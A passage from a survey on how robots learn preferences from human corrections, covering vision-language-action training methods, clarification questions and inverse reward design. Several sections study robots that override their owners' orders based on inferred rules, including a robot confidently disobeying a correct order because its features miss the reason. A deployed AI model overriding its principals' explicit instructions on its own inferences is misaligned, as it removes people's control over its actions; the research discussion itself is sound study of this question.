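GIFT builds the assumption into its instructions, which tell the language model to describe categories of objects and avoid naming individual ones. If an owner cares only about this laptop because it is borrowed, and is happy to have coffee near an old phone, the instructions steer the model away from the correct answer. In the drawer task, a diamond ring counts as valuable and a paper ring does not. Most people would accept this, but a parent whose child made the paper ring might disagree.

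Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the language model may also vary unpredictably in how general an intent it infers. It might describe the same demonstrations as protecting laptops, electronics or expensive things, and each description would match a different set of objects.

GIFT must either match an object to one from training or label it a distractor, with no option to abstain when it is unsure. It is instructed to choose "distractor" when no match is strong. This default is cautious when the robot is packing a bag, because an unfamiliar item gets left behind. It is risky when the robot is carrying coffee, because an unfamiliar device is treated as irrelevant and the cup may pass straight over it.

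The researchers run the matching ten times and keep the most common answer. If six runs matched a tablet to the laptop and four classified it as a distractor, the robot would act the same way as if all ten had matched it to the laptop. The split could roughly measure the model's uncertainty, but it would not reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

Amin and colleagues show that the error in a trajectory's score is at most L Σ(1 − K), where K is the similarity between each new state and its match, and L limits how quickly the reward can change as similarity falls. This guarantee assumes that the similarity judgements are right, so it doesn't protect against wrong matches. Their program allows K to be only 0 or 1, so a confident wrong match has K = 1 and the formula counts its error as zero. They leave for future work a version that measures its uncertainty and asks the user.

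### Learning the scope from later corrections

A robot can rely less on prior knowledge if it checks each candidate rule against more than one correction. *OopsieRecover* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) stores a correction as a small program whose two main parts are a condition for when the rule applies and a cost for what the robot should change. A vision-language model proposes the program, and the system compares it with all the corrections of the same type to reject versions that are too narrow or too permissive. The rule's scope is therefore explicit, so a user or a test can check it separately.

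Zhang and colleagues go further by letting later feedback decide how much to trust memories and general rules. In their example, a robot sets a glass beside a laptop near the table's edge, and the person says "Not there." The objection could be to the laptop or to the edge. If almost the same arrangement comes up again, the robot relies on its memory of the verdict. Otherwise, it combines the predictions of three sources:

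- memories of similar scenes;
- about 1,800 possible rules about properties such as colour, type and position;
- a simple statistical model for requirements that those rules can't express.

A source gets more weight when it predicts the person's judgments well. If the laptop is moved to the middle of the table and the person accepts a glass at the edge, rules about the laptop become more likely and rules about the edge become less likely.

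The researchers tested this on 150 simulated sites. They scored each job +1 for an acceptable action, −1 for an unacceptable one, and 0 if the robot held off or failed to complete the action. In scenes the robot hadn't seen before, the combined method averaged 0.564 per job, compared with 0.490 for memory alone. When many scenes repeated, the combined method scored 0.650 and memory alone scored 0.597. A robot that knew the true rule would have scored about 0.86. The combined method had some help, because the robot learned which actions were acceptable in each of the first four scenes. A program generated all the requirements and verdicts.

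Old memories hurt performance when the requirement changed without warning. With repeated scenes, the combined method scored 0.298 after the change, slightly below the 0.317 for memory alone, because it kept relying on earlier verdicts. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues made the robot discard old approvals that a new objection contradicted. This raised the score after the change only from 0.351 to 0.378, closing about 5% of the gap to a robot that knew the new rule.

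## Using corrections with large pretrained robot policies

The systems described so far store what they learn from a correction as weights, text or code. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a large pretrained network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot actions, has no separate place to store it. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a VLA from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. It combines a 4-billion-parameter model for images and text with an 860-million-parameter part that produces joint angles and gripper commands for 50 time steps per second.

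No single parameter in a vision-language-action model (VLA) represents "closeness to the laptop", so the robot can't respond to a push by adjusting one weight. A correction has to change the VLA's training data, the instruction it receives, or the actions it carries out.

Suppose a robot controlled by a vision-language-action model (VLA) starts to carry coffee over a laptop, and its owner takes over by remote control and steers the cup around it. This fixes that attempt, but to show that it has learned a rule, the robot must later avoid the laptop without help, even after someone has moved the laptop.

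### Copying the person's actions

The simplest way to train on interventions is to imitate them. In HG-DAgger, a widely used method, a person watches the robot and takes control when something goes wrong. The network then trains to reproduce the person's actions from the same camera images and instruction.

This is close to literal following, although more flexible than storing waypoints. The laptop appears in the network's input, so the network may adjust the robot's path when the laptop moves. But nothing in the training identifies the laptop as the reason for the detour.

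A robot that imitates corrections can also copy a recovery movement without learning when to use it. If the person waits until the gripper has missed an object, the correction starts with the arm backing away. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, found that policies trained on these late corrections often made recovery movements when nothing had gone wrong. Policies trained on corrections made before the error did so about a tenth as often.

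In this method, the robot's failed actions prompt the person to step in but are not used as training data. Other methods use them as examples of what to avoid.

### Learning from successes and failures

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues call their method RECAP. It trains a VLA on demonstrations, interventions and the robot's own attempts, both good and bad:

1. The robot attempts the task many times. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and an expert sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.
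2. A second network, the *value function*, learns to predict from the camera images and instruction how many steps remain until success. Failed attempts get a very low value.
3. The value function estimates the *advantage* of each action, which is how much better things went than expected.
4. The system labels each action "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", depending on whether its advantage exceeds a threshold for that task.
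5. The VLA trains on all the actions, with the label as an extra piece of text in its input. It therefore learns what both good and bad behaviour look like.
6. When the robot works on its own, the system always supplies the positive label, which asks for the better kind of behaviour.

The advantage over the next N steps is

A = (reward during those N steps) + V(after) − V(before),

where V is the predicted value and each step costs 1. Suppose the value function expects success in 100 steps. If it expects 80 more after the robot has taken 10, the advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10. If the robot has dropped the cup and now needs another 130 steps, the advantage is −10 − 130 + 100 = −40.

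RECAP learns from experience which of the robot's own actions were good, but it gives every human corrective action a positive label, whatever the value function estimates. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always provide good corrections, but acknowledge that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) keeps this labeling rule in a version of RECAP for humanoid robots in shops.

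This assumption is stronger than the one comparisons need, and it is risky because many of the human actions in the *Q-OIL* experiments were no better than the robot's. RECAP's experts may be more reliable, but a positive label marks their clumsy actions as just as desirable as their good ones.

### What RECAP achieved

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues tested RECAP on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. After training on its own attempts and the interventions, the model completed more than twice as many espresso and varied laundry tasks per hour as before, and failed about half as often on them. The final model succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except the varied laundry.

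These results don't show how much the corrections contributed. For T-shirts and shorts, the researchers used only the robot's own attempts, and successes per hour still rose by 50% over two rounds of training. Box assembly used 600 unassisted attempts and 360 with interventions in each round. Boxes per hour fell after the first round, then doubled after the second.

RECAP's value function also measures progress towards completing the task. If the robot carries coffee over a laptop without spilling any, a rater would probably call the attempt a success. People can teach a preference by changing what counts as success. The researchers did this by requiring a folded T-shirt to have its collar facing up. The robot then succeeded 97% of the time without any interventions, but it needed 1,200 attempts, far more than the handful of corrections per task that Jain and colleagues needed with hand-written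 features.

### Building preference pairs from interventions

Another way to use failures is to train the VLA on comparisons, without a value function. Many VLAs generate motion by gradually turning random noise into a short sequence of actions, called an *action chunk*, and the probability of any particular chunk is hard to calculate. The training method therefore uses the network's error ℓ in reproducing a chunk as a substitute, with a low error meaning that the chunk is likely. In the version that Jiang and colleagues use, the pairwise comparison loss from earlier becomes

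L = −log [1 / (1 + exp(−β[ℓ(robot's chunk) − ℓ(person's chunk)]))].

The loss depends only on the difference between the errors, so training can reduce it while making the network worse at producing the person's motion. Suppose both errors start at 1 and β = 1, so the formula gives the person's chunk a 50% chance of being preferred. If training raises the error to 3 for the person's chunk and 8 for the robot's, that chance rises to over 99% and the loss falls almost to zero.

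*FlowPRO* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds two safeguards to the comparison loss. One term keeps the network close to its earlier behaviour on both chunks, and another trains it to imitate the person's chunk directly. On a cosmetics-packing task, the full method succeeded 94% of the time after one round of training, while the comparison loss alone succeeded 13% of the time.

To collect fair comparisons, Wu and colleagues rewind the robot to a point just before its mistake. A headset shows the operator an image of the scene as it was at that point so they can put the objects back. The operator then demonstrates a better continuation, which gives the system a good and a bad trajectory from the same starting point.

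Once the two trajectories separate, however, the robot has no good action to copy at most positions on the bad one. For these positions, FlowPRO computes a curve that leads back to the operator's path. This gives the robot a comparison at each position instead of one for the whole trajectory, but nobody has demonstrated the return path.

The researchers tested this with a two-armed robot that packed cosmetics, fitted pen caps, inserted USB plugs and filled pencil cases. The table gives average success over the four tasks after three rounds of training. π0 and π0.5 are earlier VLAs from Physical Intelligence.

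| Training method | Starting from π0 | Starting from π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 83.5% | 84.8% |
| Imitation, with more weight on recent corrections | 88.3% | 90.3% |
| Positive and negative labels, as in RECAP | 91.3% | 91.8% |
| Comparisons between whole trajectories | 90.3% | 92.3% |
| FlowPRO | 95.5% | 96.5% |

Giving recent corrections more weight, without any comparisons, provides a little under half of FlowPRO's advantage over ordinary imitation. Comparisons helped most when objects started in positions missing from the original training data. After one round on the cosmetics task, imitation alone succeeded 90% of the time from familiar positions and 75% from unfamiliar ones, while FlowPRO succeeded 94% and 91% of the time. This is evidence that learning what to avoid helps a skill carry over to new positions. The study did not test whether the robot learned anyone's preferences.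 *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026) describes a larger robot-learning system that has adopted FlowPRO's training method.

### When comparisons do worse than copying

Jiang and colleagues found that the benefit depends on when people step in. Their operators wore a headset that showed the robot's planned motion for the next 1.5 seconds, so they could take over before a mistake. While they were in control, the policy kept generating motions that the robot did not carry out, and the system compared each one with what the robot did next.

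The researchers tested imitation and comparisons on four tasks with a diffusion policy, which generates motion from noise but has no large pretrained language model. The table gives average success, based on 100 attempts per figure.

| When people stepped in | Imitation | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Without a preview, often after an error | 37% | 31% |
| With a preview, before an expected error | 40% | 54% |
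| A mixture of the two | 52% | 12% |

Comparisons did better only with the previewed corrections, and their best result was about the same as imitation's best. The collapse with mixed data is hard to explain. It may have happened because this method, unlike FlowPRO, has no term that makes the network imitate the corrections directly, so less stops the network from drifting away from both options.

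While the person stays in control, the system also treats every proposal as rejected except the last one before they let go. But someone concentrating on a difficult grasp may not have looked at the preview.

Jiang and colleagues also tested X-VLA, a vision-language-action model, on three of the tasks. It averaged 76.9% success when trained on comparisons with previewed corrections, and 57.8% when trained by imitation without previews. The timing and the training method both differed, so this result doesn't show which one helped.

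### What one sentence can fix

Retraining a VLA takes time, and the person watching usually knows at once what went wrong. Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, tested how much a single sentence can do when the VLA's parameters stay fixed. They ran two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on 90 simulated tasks outside their fine-tuning data and sorted the instructions that failed by cause:

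| Failure | Example | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstands the instruction | Takes the bowl in the middle of the image, not the middle of the row | 47% | 50% |
| Picks the wrong object | Takes a can when asked for the milk | 25% | 22% |
| Reaches the right target but misjudges distance or force | Grasps too high | 23% | 22% |
| Abandons a later step | Completes the first part and stops | 5% | 7% |

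Their method, CorrectVLA, addresses only the third kind of failure. A person watches a video of a failed attempt and writes something like "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds." A language model turns this into a direction, a size and a time window. The system then adds a small downward movement to the VLA's actions during that second and otherwise leaves control to the VLA. CorrectVLA distinguishes "slightly" from "much", unlike the comparative-language method of Yang and colleagues.

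In simulation, retrying with a correction succeeded after 65 of 139 failures on familiar tasks and 33 of 328 on unfamiliar ones. The success rate on unfamiliar tasks is low partly because only four of those instructions received corrections. Kwon and colleagues didn't test retrying without a correction, so some of the successful retries might have succeeded anyway.

The results on a real arm are more convincing because the robot applied the correction in every trial, including those that might have succeeded without it. After the researchers moved the arm's base, π0.5 often missed its grasp. Corrections that took 40 to 80 seconds to write raised success from 10 of 30 trials to all 30 in each of two tests with a familiar object, and from 2 of 30 to 24 of 30 with a new one. The robot failed every time at folding a shirt and stacking boxes, with or without a correction, because it abandoned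 steps rather than misjudging distances.

A correction can also spoil attempts that would have worked. In one simulated task with a microwave, corrections turned 5 of 9 failures into successes but made 8 of 41 successful attempts fail. The researchers wrote all the corrections themselves, so the study doesn't show how well ordinary users would judge the size and timing of a correction.

Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the robot learns nothing from these sentences. The system follows the words literally, as a robot might follow a push, and replays the same movement at the same time in each attempt. If the owner used such a sentence to make the robot lift the coffee over the laptop, and then moved the laptop, the robot would still raise the cup at the same moment as before.

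### Why a VLA may not understand a correction

A VLA learns to follow task instructions such as "put the milk in the basket", so giving it a correction such as "push right, slightly" directly may not work. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RoboThink* with a *world action model*, a related type of policy that builds on a network trained to generate video. They added a random offset to the simulated robot's movements, which reduced its success rate to 42%. When they also described the necessary adjustment in the instruction, the success rate fell further, to 16%.

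The policy also had trouble changing tasks midway. If it had started on the wrong object, it succeeded after a corrected instruction only 7% of the time, because the training data contained few half-finished wrong tasks. RoboThink therefore has the robot retrace its movements before following the new instruction. This way, the robot completed at least 91% of misheard or changed requests.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues handled corrections to the motion itself by training the policy to read feedback through a separate input. They paired the same scene with different feedback and different target motions, so the policy couldn't learn the right motion from the scene alone. Success with the random offset rose to 84%. However, the feedback came from an AI model and described a mechanical fault rather than a person's preference.

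### Learning what to say and when to say nothing

In *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026) leave the VLA unchanged and train a second model to give it better instructions. They first have a model describe each step in videos of the robot. A language model then writes 16 variations on a sequence of instructions, and they run the VLA with each one to see which works best. The second model learns to produce the most successful wordings as the robot works.

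New wording that helps in one scene can do harm in another. Jeong and colleagues therefore train a predictor to estimate whether new wording will improve on the user's original instruction, and they use *conformal prediction* to set the threshold the estimate must exceed for the robot to use the new wording. Suppose new wording made things worse in 100 test situations. To limit the risk to 10%, they choose a threshold that the estimate exceeds in only about ten of those situations. When the estimate is below the threshold, the robot keeps the original instruction.

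In environments where the second model had trained, the complete system improved on the VLA alone by 24.7% in simulation and 65.0% on a real arm. The threshold also reduced harmful changes in unfamiliar scenes. Its guarantee applies only if new situations resemble the ones used to set it, so it offers little assurance in a home that differs in ways those situations didn't cover.

The second model also learns from whether the robot completed the task, which requires no human correction. If "move the cup straight to the owner" works more often than "pass the coffee", the system will prefer it, even if the straight path crosses the laptop.

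### Coaching that lasts after the coach stops

A spoken correction can have a lasting effect if the robot later trains on the result. *CoachSI* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated kitchen robots that could carry out individual steps but often got stuck partway through a longer task. When a robot continued from one of these points with only its original instruction, it made no further progress within 320 steps in 97% of cases. Telling the robot the correct next step, such as "turn on the front right burner", made it 4.6 times as likely to complete the next part of the task.

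The coach was a vision-language model, which chose the next step from a prepared list. Tao and colleagues kept the attempts that succeeded with coaching and replaced the coach's words with the original instruction for the whole task. They then trained a world action model on these attempts and tested it without the coach, on the same 18 tasks in new kitchens:

| Policy | Success |
|---|---|
| Original policy | 47.4% |
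| Original policy with the coach still present | 41.9% |
| Trained on more human demonstrations | 49.4% |
| Trained on its own uncoached successes | 51.9% |
| Trained on successes with a coach that saw camera images | 56.8% |
| Trained on successes with a coach that read the simulator's state | 59.3% |

The coach lowered the overall success rate while it was present, even though it rescued 28.7% of the attempts that the policy would have failed alone. It must therefore have disrupted others that would have succeeded. Training only on the coached successes kept the useful advice and discarded most of the harmful advice.

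The improvement lasted without the coach and carried over to new kitchens, so the robot learned more than how to repair one attempt. But it learned which step comes next in tasks it had practised, and the study didn't test whether this helped with new tasks. The same training on "stay away from the laptop" might make the robot avoid the laptop without being told. But the training would also replace that sentence with "bring me the coffee", which would remove the only explicit statement of the reason for avoiding the laptop.

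*RoboPrompt* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach with human corrections on a real arm. A person draws a line on the camera image, marks a point or gives a rough direction. A small model turns this into a draft motion, which the main policy refines. The person's input has the most influence at first, and control then gradually returns to the policy.

The researchers then retrain the policy on successful attempts that resemble expert demonstrations and don't take too long. After two or three rounds, π0.5's average success on three tasks rose by 15.5%, and the average number of interventions fell from 2.86 to 1.60. The filter removes hesitant or roundabout motions, which makes sense when the person only wants the task done. But it could also discard a long detour around a laptop if the experts had always taken the direct path.

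## Deciding when to follow, infer or ask

If a training filter discards an owner's detour because experts took the direct path, it gives an estimate of what people want more weight than what this owner did. Any robot that infers rules can face a similar conflict. For example, a robot that has learned to keep coffee away from a laptop may be told to carry a cup over it. The robot can follow the order, act on the rule or ask.

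The argument for acting on the rule has three premises:

1. People's orders and corrections are imperfect, so a robot that follows them exactly sometimes gives people less than they want.
2. The same orders and corrections contain information about what people want.
3. The robot's model of people is accurate enough to extract that information.

The *Q-OIL* experiments support the first premise, and the training results of Jain and colleagues support the second. The third is much less secure.

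### When inference beats obedience

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, test the argument with a simple model. In each round, a person who knows the true reward function orders the robot to take an action. The robot doesn't know the weights, but it remembers all the orders so far and may choose a different action. Its choice has no effect on the next round. The *autonomy advantage* is the extra reward that the robot earns, on average, compared with following the order:

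Δ = E[R(robot's action) − R(ordered action)].

A robot that always obeys has Δ = 0. The best possible robot works out how likely each set of weights is, given the orders, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. The ordered action is always one of its options, so on average its choice can't be worse than obeying. This robot would always obey people who never made mistakes, but when people do make mistakes, it can do better than an obedient robot only by sometimes disobeying.

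Suppose an owner presses one of two buttons to send a robot around the laptop or over it, and hits the wrong one 20% of the time. A robot that always obeys takes the wrong path 20% of the time. A second robot starts by treating the two preferences as equally likely, then receives nine orders for the detour and one for the direct path. Each order multiplies the odds of the preference it expresses by four, so the odds in favour of the detour are 4⁸, or 65,536 to 1. If the next order is for the direct path, the odds are still 16,384 to 1, so the robot takes the detour anyway and is almost certainly right.

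Now suppose the owner ordered the direct path because the laptop was under a waterproof cover, and the robot's model has no feature for covers. The order is correct, but the robot's calculation is the same as before, so it disobeys with the same confidence.

In simulations with ten actions and ten features, Milli and colleagues found that a robot with the right features got more reward than one that always obeyed. It became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the best orders. A robot with missing features disobeyed too often and could get less reward than the always-obedient one. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient, but it still got more reward than the always-obedient one.

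A small example from the paper shows why missing features lead a robot to disobey. Three actions have the feature values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Unless the two weights add up to zero, either the first or the third action has the highest reward. A robot with only these two features will refuse an order for the middle action, however often the person repeats it. A third feature that favoured the middle action would let the robot make sense of the order.

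Milli and colleagues suggest that the robot obey its first few orders and check whether its features can explain them. If they can't, the robot should keep obeying. This check worked in simulation, but it would miss a false explanation that fits the orders, such as the rule about the table edge. The study involved no real people. Its theorem also concerns average reward, so even a robot with a perfect model may be wrong when it matters most.

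### Is the person trying to teach?

A robot can also misjudge whether a person is trying to teach it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, distinguish a *literal* person, who simply does what they want done, from a *pedagogic* one, who chooses actions that teach the robot. Their "literal robot" assumes the person isn't teaching, but it still infers a reward function, unlike a robot that follows corrections literally.

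In one example, a robot watches someone walk to a goal and must infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a teacher always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot initially considers both rules equally likely, then sees the person take the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, the probability that grass is forbidden rises to 1/(1 + 0.5), or 67%. If it assumes the person is teaching, the probability rises to 100%. A robot that mistakes a literal person for a teacher would therefore be certain that grass is forbidden when it should be only 67% sure.

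The opposite mistake is never worse, provided that the person and the robot share the same goal. Milli and Dragan prove this by ranking four pairs from best to worst, with ties possible:

1. A teacher and a robot that expects teaching.
2. A teacher and a robot that doesn't expect it.
3. A literal person and a robot that doesn't expect teaching.
4. A literal person and a robot that expects it.

The first pair does at least as well as the second because its robot responds best to a teacher. The second does at least as well as the third because the teacher's actions are meant to help the second pair's robot, and the proof assumes that those actions don't make the result worse. The third does at least as well as the fourth because its robot responds best to a literal person.

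Milli and Dragan then used data from 60 people who moved through a grid with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or cost two points, which gave eight possible reward functions. One group earned points only for their own moves, while the other also earned the points scored by a learner who would see their route. As the proof predicts, the robot that expected teaching did worst with people who weren't teaching. Surprisingly, it also did slightly worse than the other robot with people who were trying to teach, although that difference was not significant.

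Part of the reason may be that people asked to teach don't always do so. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of them. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90%, too small a drop to explain the result. A model that predicted people's moves better didn't help either, because a model can be better for predicting actions but worse for inferring the reasons behind them.

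These were demonstrations on a grid, but the same problem affects how a robot interprets silence. If an owner watches the arm carry coffee over a phone and does nothing, a robot that expects teaching will take this as strong evidence that phones don't matter. In the pick-and-place study, even people who thought they were teaching withheld necessary corrections, so it is safer to assume people aren't teaching.

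### Rules that fail in new situations

A robot that makes an error in these simulations loses points, but in a kitchen it can spill coffee into a keyboard. If it has learned a false rule, such as the one about the table edge, the owner might not find out until the spill.

Optimisation makes this kind of failure more likely because the motions with the highest learned scores can be unlike any in the training data, and the score is least reliable for such motions. This happened with the feeding robot's spoon. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* relates such failures to *goal misgeneralisation*, in which behaviour that fits the intended goal during training later turns out to serve a different one.

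Writing the reward function by hand doesn't remove the problem, because designers also think of particular situations. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, therefore treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one. They assume that the designer chose weights that produce good behaviour in the training environment. If w̃ is the written set of weights, the probability that the designer really meant w is

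P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(βw·Φ̃) / Z(w).

Φ̃ is the list of average feature values the robot produces when it follows the written reward in training. β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards, and Z(w) adjusts for the other rewards the designer could have written. If training contained no phones, the phone feature was always zero, so every weight on it fits equally well. A written weight of 0 for phones therefore gives the robot no information about how to treat them.

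The robot also has to act on this uncertainty. In an invented example, a designer penalised path length with a weight of −1 and never considered phones. A phone now lies under the direct path, and the robot considers weights of −2, 0 and 2 on closeness to the phone equally likely.

| Path | Closeness to phone | Length | Reward if weight is −2 | Reward if weight is 0 | Reward if weight is 2 | Worst case |
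|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.8 | 0.5 | −2.1 | −0.5 | 1.1 | −2.1 |
| Detour | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.9 | −0.7 | −0.5 | −0.9 |

A robot that takes the written reward literally chooses the direct path, and so does one that averages over the three weights, because their average is 0. Only a robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested worst-case planning in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The designer's training map contained dirt, grass and a target, but 5% of the test map was lava. Robots that used inverse reward design entered the lava less often than those that followed the written reward, even when the robots had no feature for lava and received only 50 raw measurements per square. All the methods did much worse when the reward depended on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

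A cautious robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. If the new object were a coaster where the owner wanted the cup, the robot in the table's example would still steer around it. Worst-case planning also depends on where the designer sets the zero point for feature values, which is an arbitrary choice. If the designer subtracted 0.8 from every closeness value, the worst cases would become −0.5 for the direct path and −2.1 for the detour, and the robot would switch to the direct path. In the researchers' tests, the zero point that worked best was the average feature values from training. Because training included no phones, that choice gives the values in the table.

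The same reasoning applies to a push, which is evidence about the scene where it happened. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to be essential, since a robot can't tell a phone from a coaster through caution alone.

### Preferences that change and people who disagree

People often find out what they like by trying things, so they may not have the fixed preferences we have assumed so far. In an example from *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), a robot helps someone organise a desk while that person is still learning which arrangement suits them. A robot that assumes the person already knows will infer the wrong preferences.

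The coffee's owner may push the cup far from the laptop on Monday, then find it out of reach and push it closer on Wednesday. A robot that gives both pushes equal weight settles on a distance in between, which the owner never wanted. Giving the later push more weight solves this but makes the robot more sensitive to a single careless push.

*Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics* (2022) argues that a robot that adapts to people also alters their behaviour and preferences, which makes it unclear which preference is the "true" one. An owner who stops correcting a robot's long detour may have come to like it or may have given up, so a drop in corrections is an ambiguous sign of success.

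Other people's preferences also matter. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) treats one user preferring an option that another dislikes as a conflict, and describes an algorithm that weighs the users' arguments to select a winner. *COMMET* (2025) includes the case where someone else tries to command a household robot mid-task. It uses a language model to predict which response the user would prefer, but that prediction doesn't determine how the robot should treat the other person.

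Adding up everyone's rewards can be unsafe. Suppose a robot carrying hot coffee can take a short path over a visitor's lap. If that path is worth 3 to the owner and −2 to the visitor, the total is positive, so the robot would take it. The robot also has to judge whose orders to follow. In an example from Milli and colleagues, a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it drives too fast in snow, but shouldn't let a child switch on manual mode by accident.

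### When a question is worth its cost

A robot that is unsure can ask. If an answer would remove the uncertainty, the robot should ask when

p × L > c,

where p is the chance that its planned action is wrong, L is the loss if it is, and c is the cost of the question to the person.

| Planned action | Chance of error | Loss if wrong | Expected loss | Cost of asking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
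| Carry coffee over an unfamiliar device | 10% | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | Ask |
| Carry coffee over a place mat | 10% | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.1 | Act |

The robot is equally unsure in both cases, but only the first mistake is serious enough to justify a question. With these values of p and c, the break-even loss is 1.

Answers are not always reliable, so a question may lower the chance of error from p to p′ rather than to zero. It is then worth asking when (p − p′)L > c. A confusing question that lowers the chance from 10% to 9.5% isn't worth asking even about the device, because it saves only 0.05. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, choose questions partly for how easily people can answer them, since difficult ones can lead to wrong answers and further questions.

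*MIGU* (2026) uses a more general rule for robot arms. The robot works out how well it could act after each possible answer, averages over the answers and subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks only if the result is better than acting immediately. Under this rule, an informative question may not be worth asking. For example, if the laptop is the only object on the table, the robot would act the same way whether the owner protects it because it is electronic or because it is fragile.

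A robot may also have better options than asking. If a detour around the device carries a loss of only 0.05, it is better than a question that carries a loss of 0.1. And if the owner can fix a mistake with a light push, the loss from the mistake may be smaller than the loss from asking. But a push can't undo a coffee spill, so the robot shouldn't count on a later correction when the damage would be permanent.

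The rule also needs an accurate p. Suppose the loss is 5 and the robot estimates the chance of error at 1% when it is actually 10%. It calculates an expected loss of 0.05 and acts, although the true expected loss is 0.5.

### How well current systems ask

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues built a similar rule into REVOIR, a language model system described in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026). REVOIR lists what the user might want, simulates answers to possible questions and asks only if the expected benefit outweighs the burden of asking. They tested it on simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk.

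Without examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied about half of the preferences, almost the same share as a system that always asked, but it asked one eleventh as many questions. With such examples, it satisfied 56% to 59%. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR.

In a separate question-answering test, REVOIR asked fewer questions when users could correct it afterwards. Ordinary reasoning models didn't make this adjustment, and they asked fewer questions when researchers set them to reason for longer. Language models played the users in these tests, so the reduction in questions may differ with real people.

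Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, tested calibrated questions on a real arm. The robot samples ten possible motions, predicts their outcomes and describes them in words. A vision-language model then estimates how likely each description is to match the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. Conformal prediction, the calibration method described earlier, determines which options remain plausible:

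- If one motion remains, the robot carries it out.
- If several options remain, it asks the user.
- If only "none of the above" remains, it requests a physical intervention and trains on it.

A robot told to "Put the block in my dominant-hand side hole" should ask a question, because it doesn't know whether the user is left-handed. The researchers used 80 pairs of a starting scene and an instruction for calibration, and aimed to keep all the correct options in at least 85% of cases. The model that performed best first listed the user's possible intentions and then judged the motions under each one. Reasoning step by step without that list often made the robot ask in almost every case.

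The physical interventions also fell. The table gives the share of time steps that required human input.

| Task | Yuan and colleagues | Person steps in when they see fit | Robot asks when its networks disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup in a bin | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Insert a block | 5% | 6% | 26% |

These figures count a question as a single time step of human effort, so asking adds little to the measured effort. The guarantee also assumes that the outcome descriptions are accurate. The earlier *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) calibrated a language model's plans in a similar way, but assumed that the robot could carry out any plan it chose.

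General-purpose models differ widely in how often they ask. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), models received instructions for placing pieces. In the version with images, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification in 3.5% of turns, GPT-5 in 16.7% and GPT-5.5 in 6.2%. The paper found that the models' uncertainty was too weak a signal to trigger hedging reliably. A designer therefore can't assume that a newer model will ask at the right moments.

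### What questions cost people

How much a question burdens a person depends on when the robot asks it. *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of teaching a household robot about personal objects, such as which mug belongs to whom. Eighteen people tidied objects in a simulated home. They decided for themselves what to teach, answered questions afterwards, or answered questions while they worked.

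Questions asked during the task and questions asked later both made it easier for people to tell what the robot still needed to know. Overall workload did not differ significantly. People had less context to reconstruct when the robot asked during the task, although some found that these questions interrupted their actions. Eleven of the 18 participants ranked questions during the task first, while others preferred to answer later.

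*Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) summarises an older experiment with computer tasks that found clearer harm from interruptions. Those made during a task led to more errors, longer completion times and more anxiety than those made at natural breaks. A robot could therefore use a higher c while its owner is busy. If the chance of error is 10% and the loss is 3, a question is worth asking when c is 0.1 but not when it is 0.5. In the second case, the robot could take a cautious path for now and ask during the next break.

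Some performance measures don't account for how serious each mistake is. *PACT* (2026) divides a robot's accuracy by one plus the number of questions it asks per step. A robot that is right 80% of the time without asking scores 0.80. One that asks at every other step and is right 95% of the time scores 0.95/1.5, or 0.63. The first robot scores higher even if all its extra mistakes are serious ones, such as spilling coffee on a laptop.

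### The case for literal obedience

A robot that only follows corrections is easier to predict, because a push changes only the motion the owner is watching. In the study by Losey and colleagues, learning from pushes did not make the robot more predictable.

Obedience also makes it clearer who is accountable. If the cup goes where the owner sent it, the owner made the choice. But if the robot overrides the owner because of a rule it inferred from last month's pushes, responsibility may be split between the owner, the designer of the features and the supplier of the language model. A record of the rule and the corrections it came from would help, but many learned policies have no readable rule to record.

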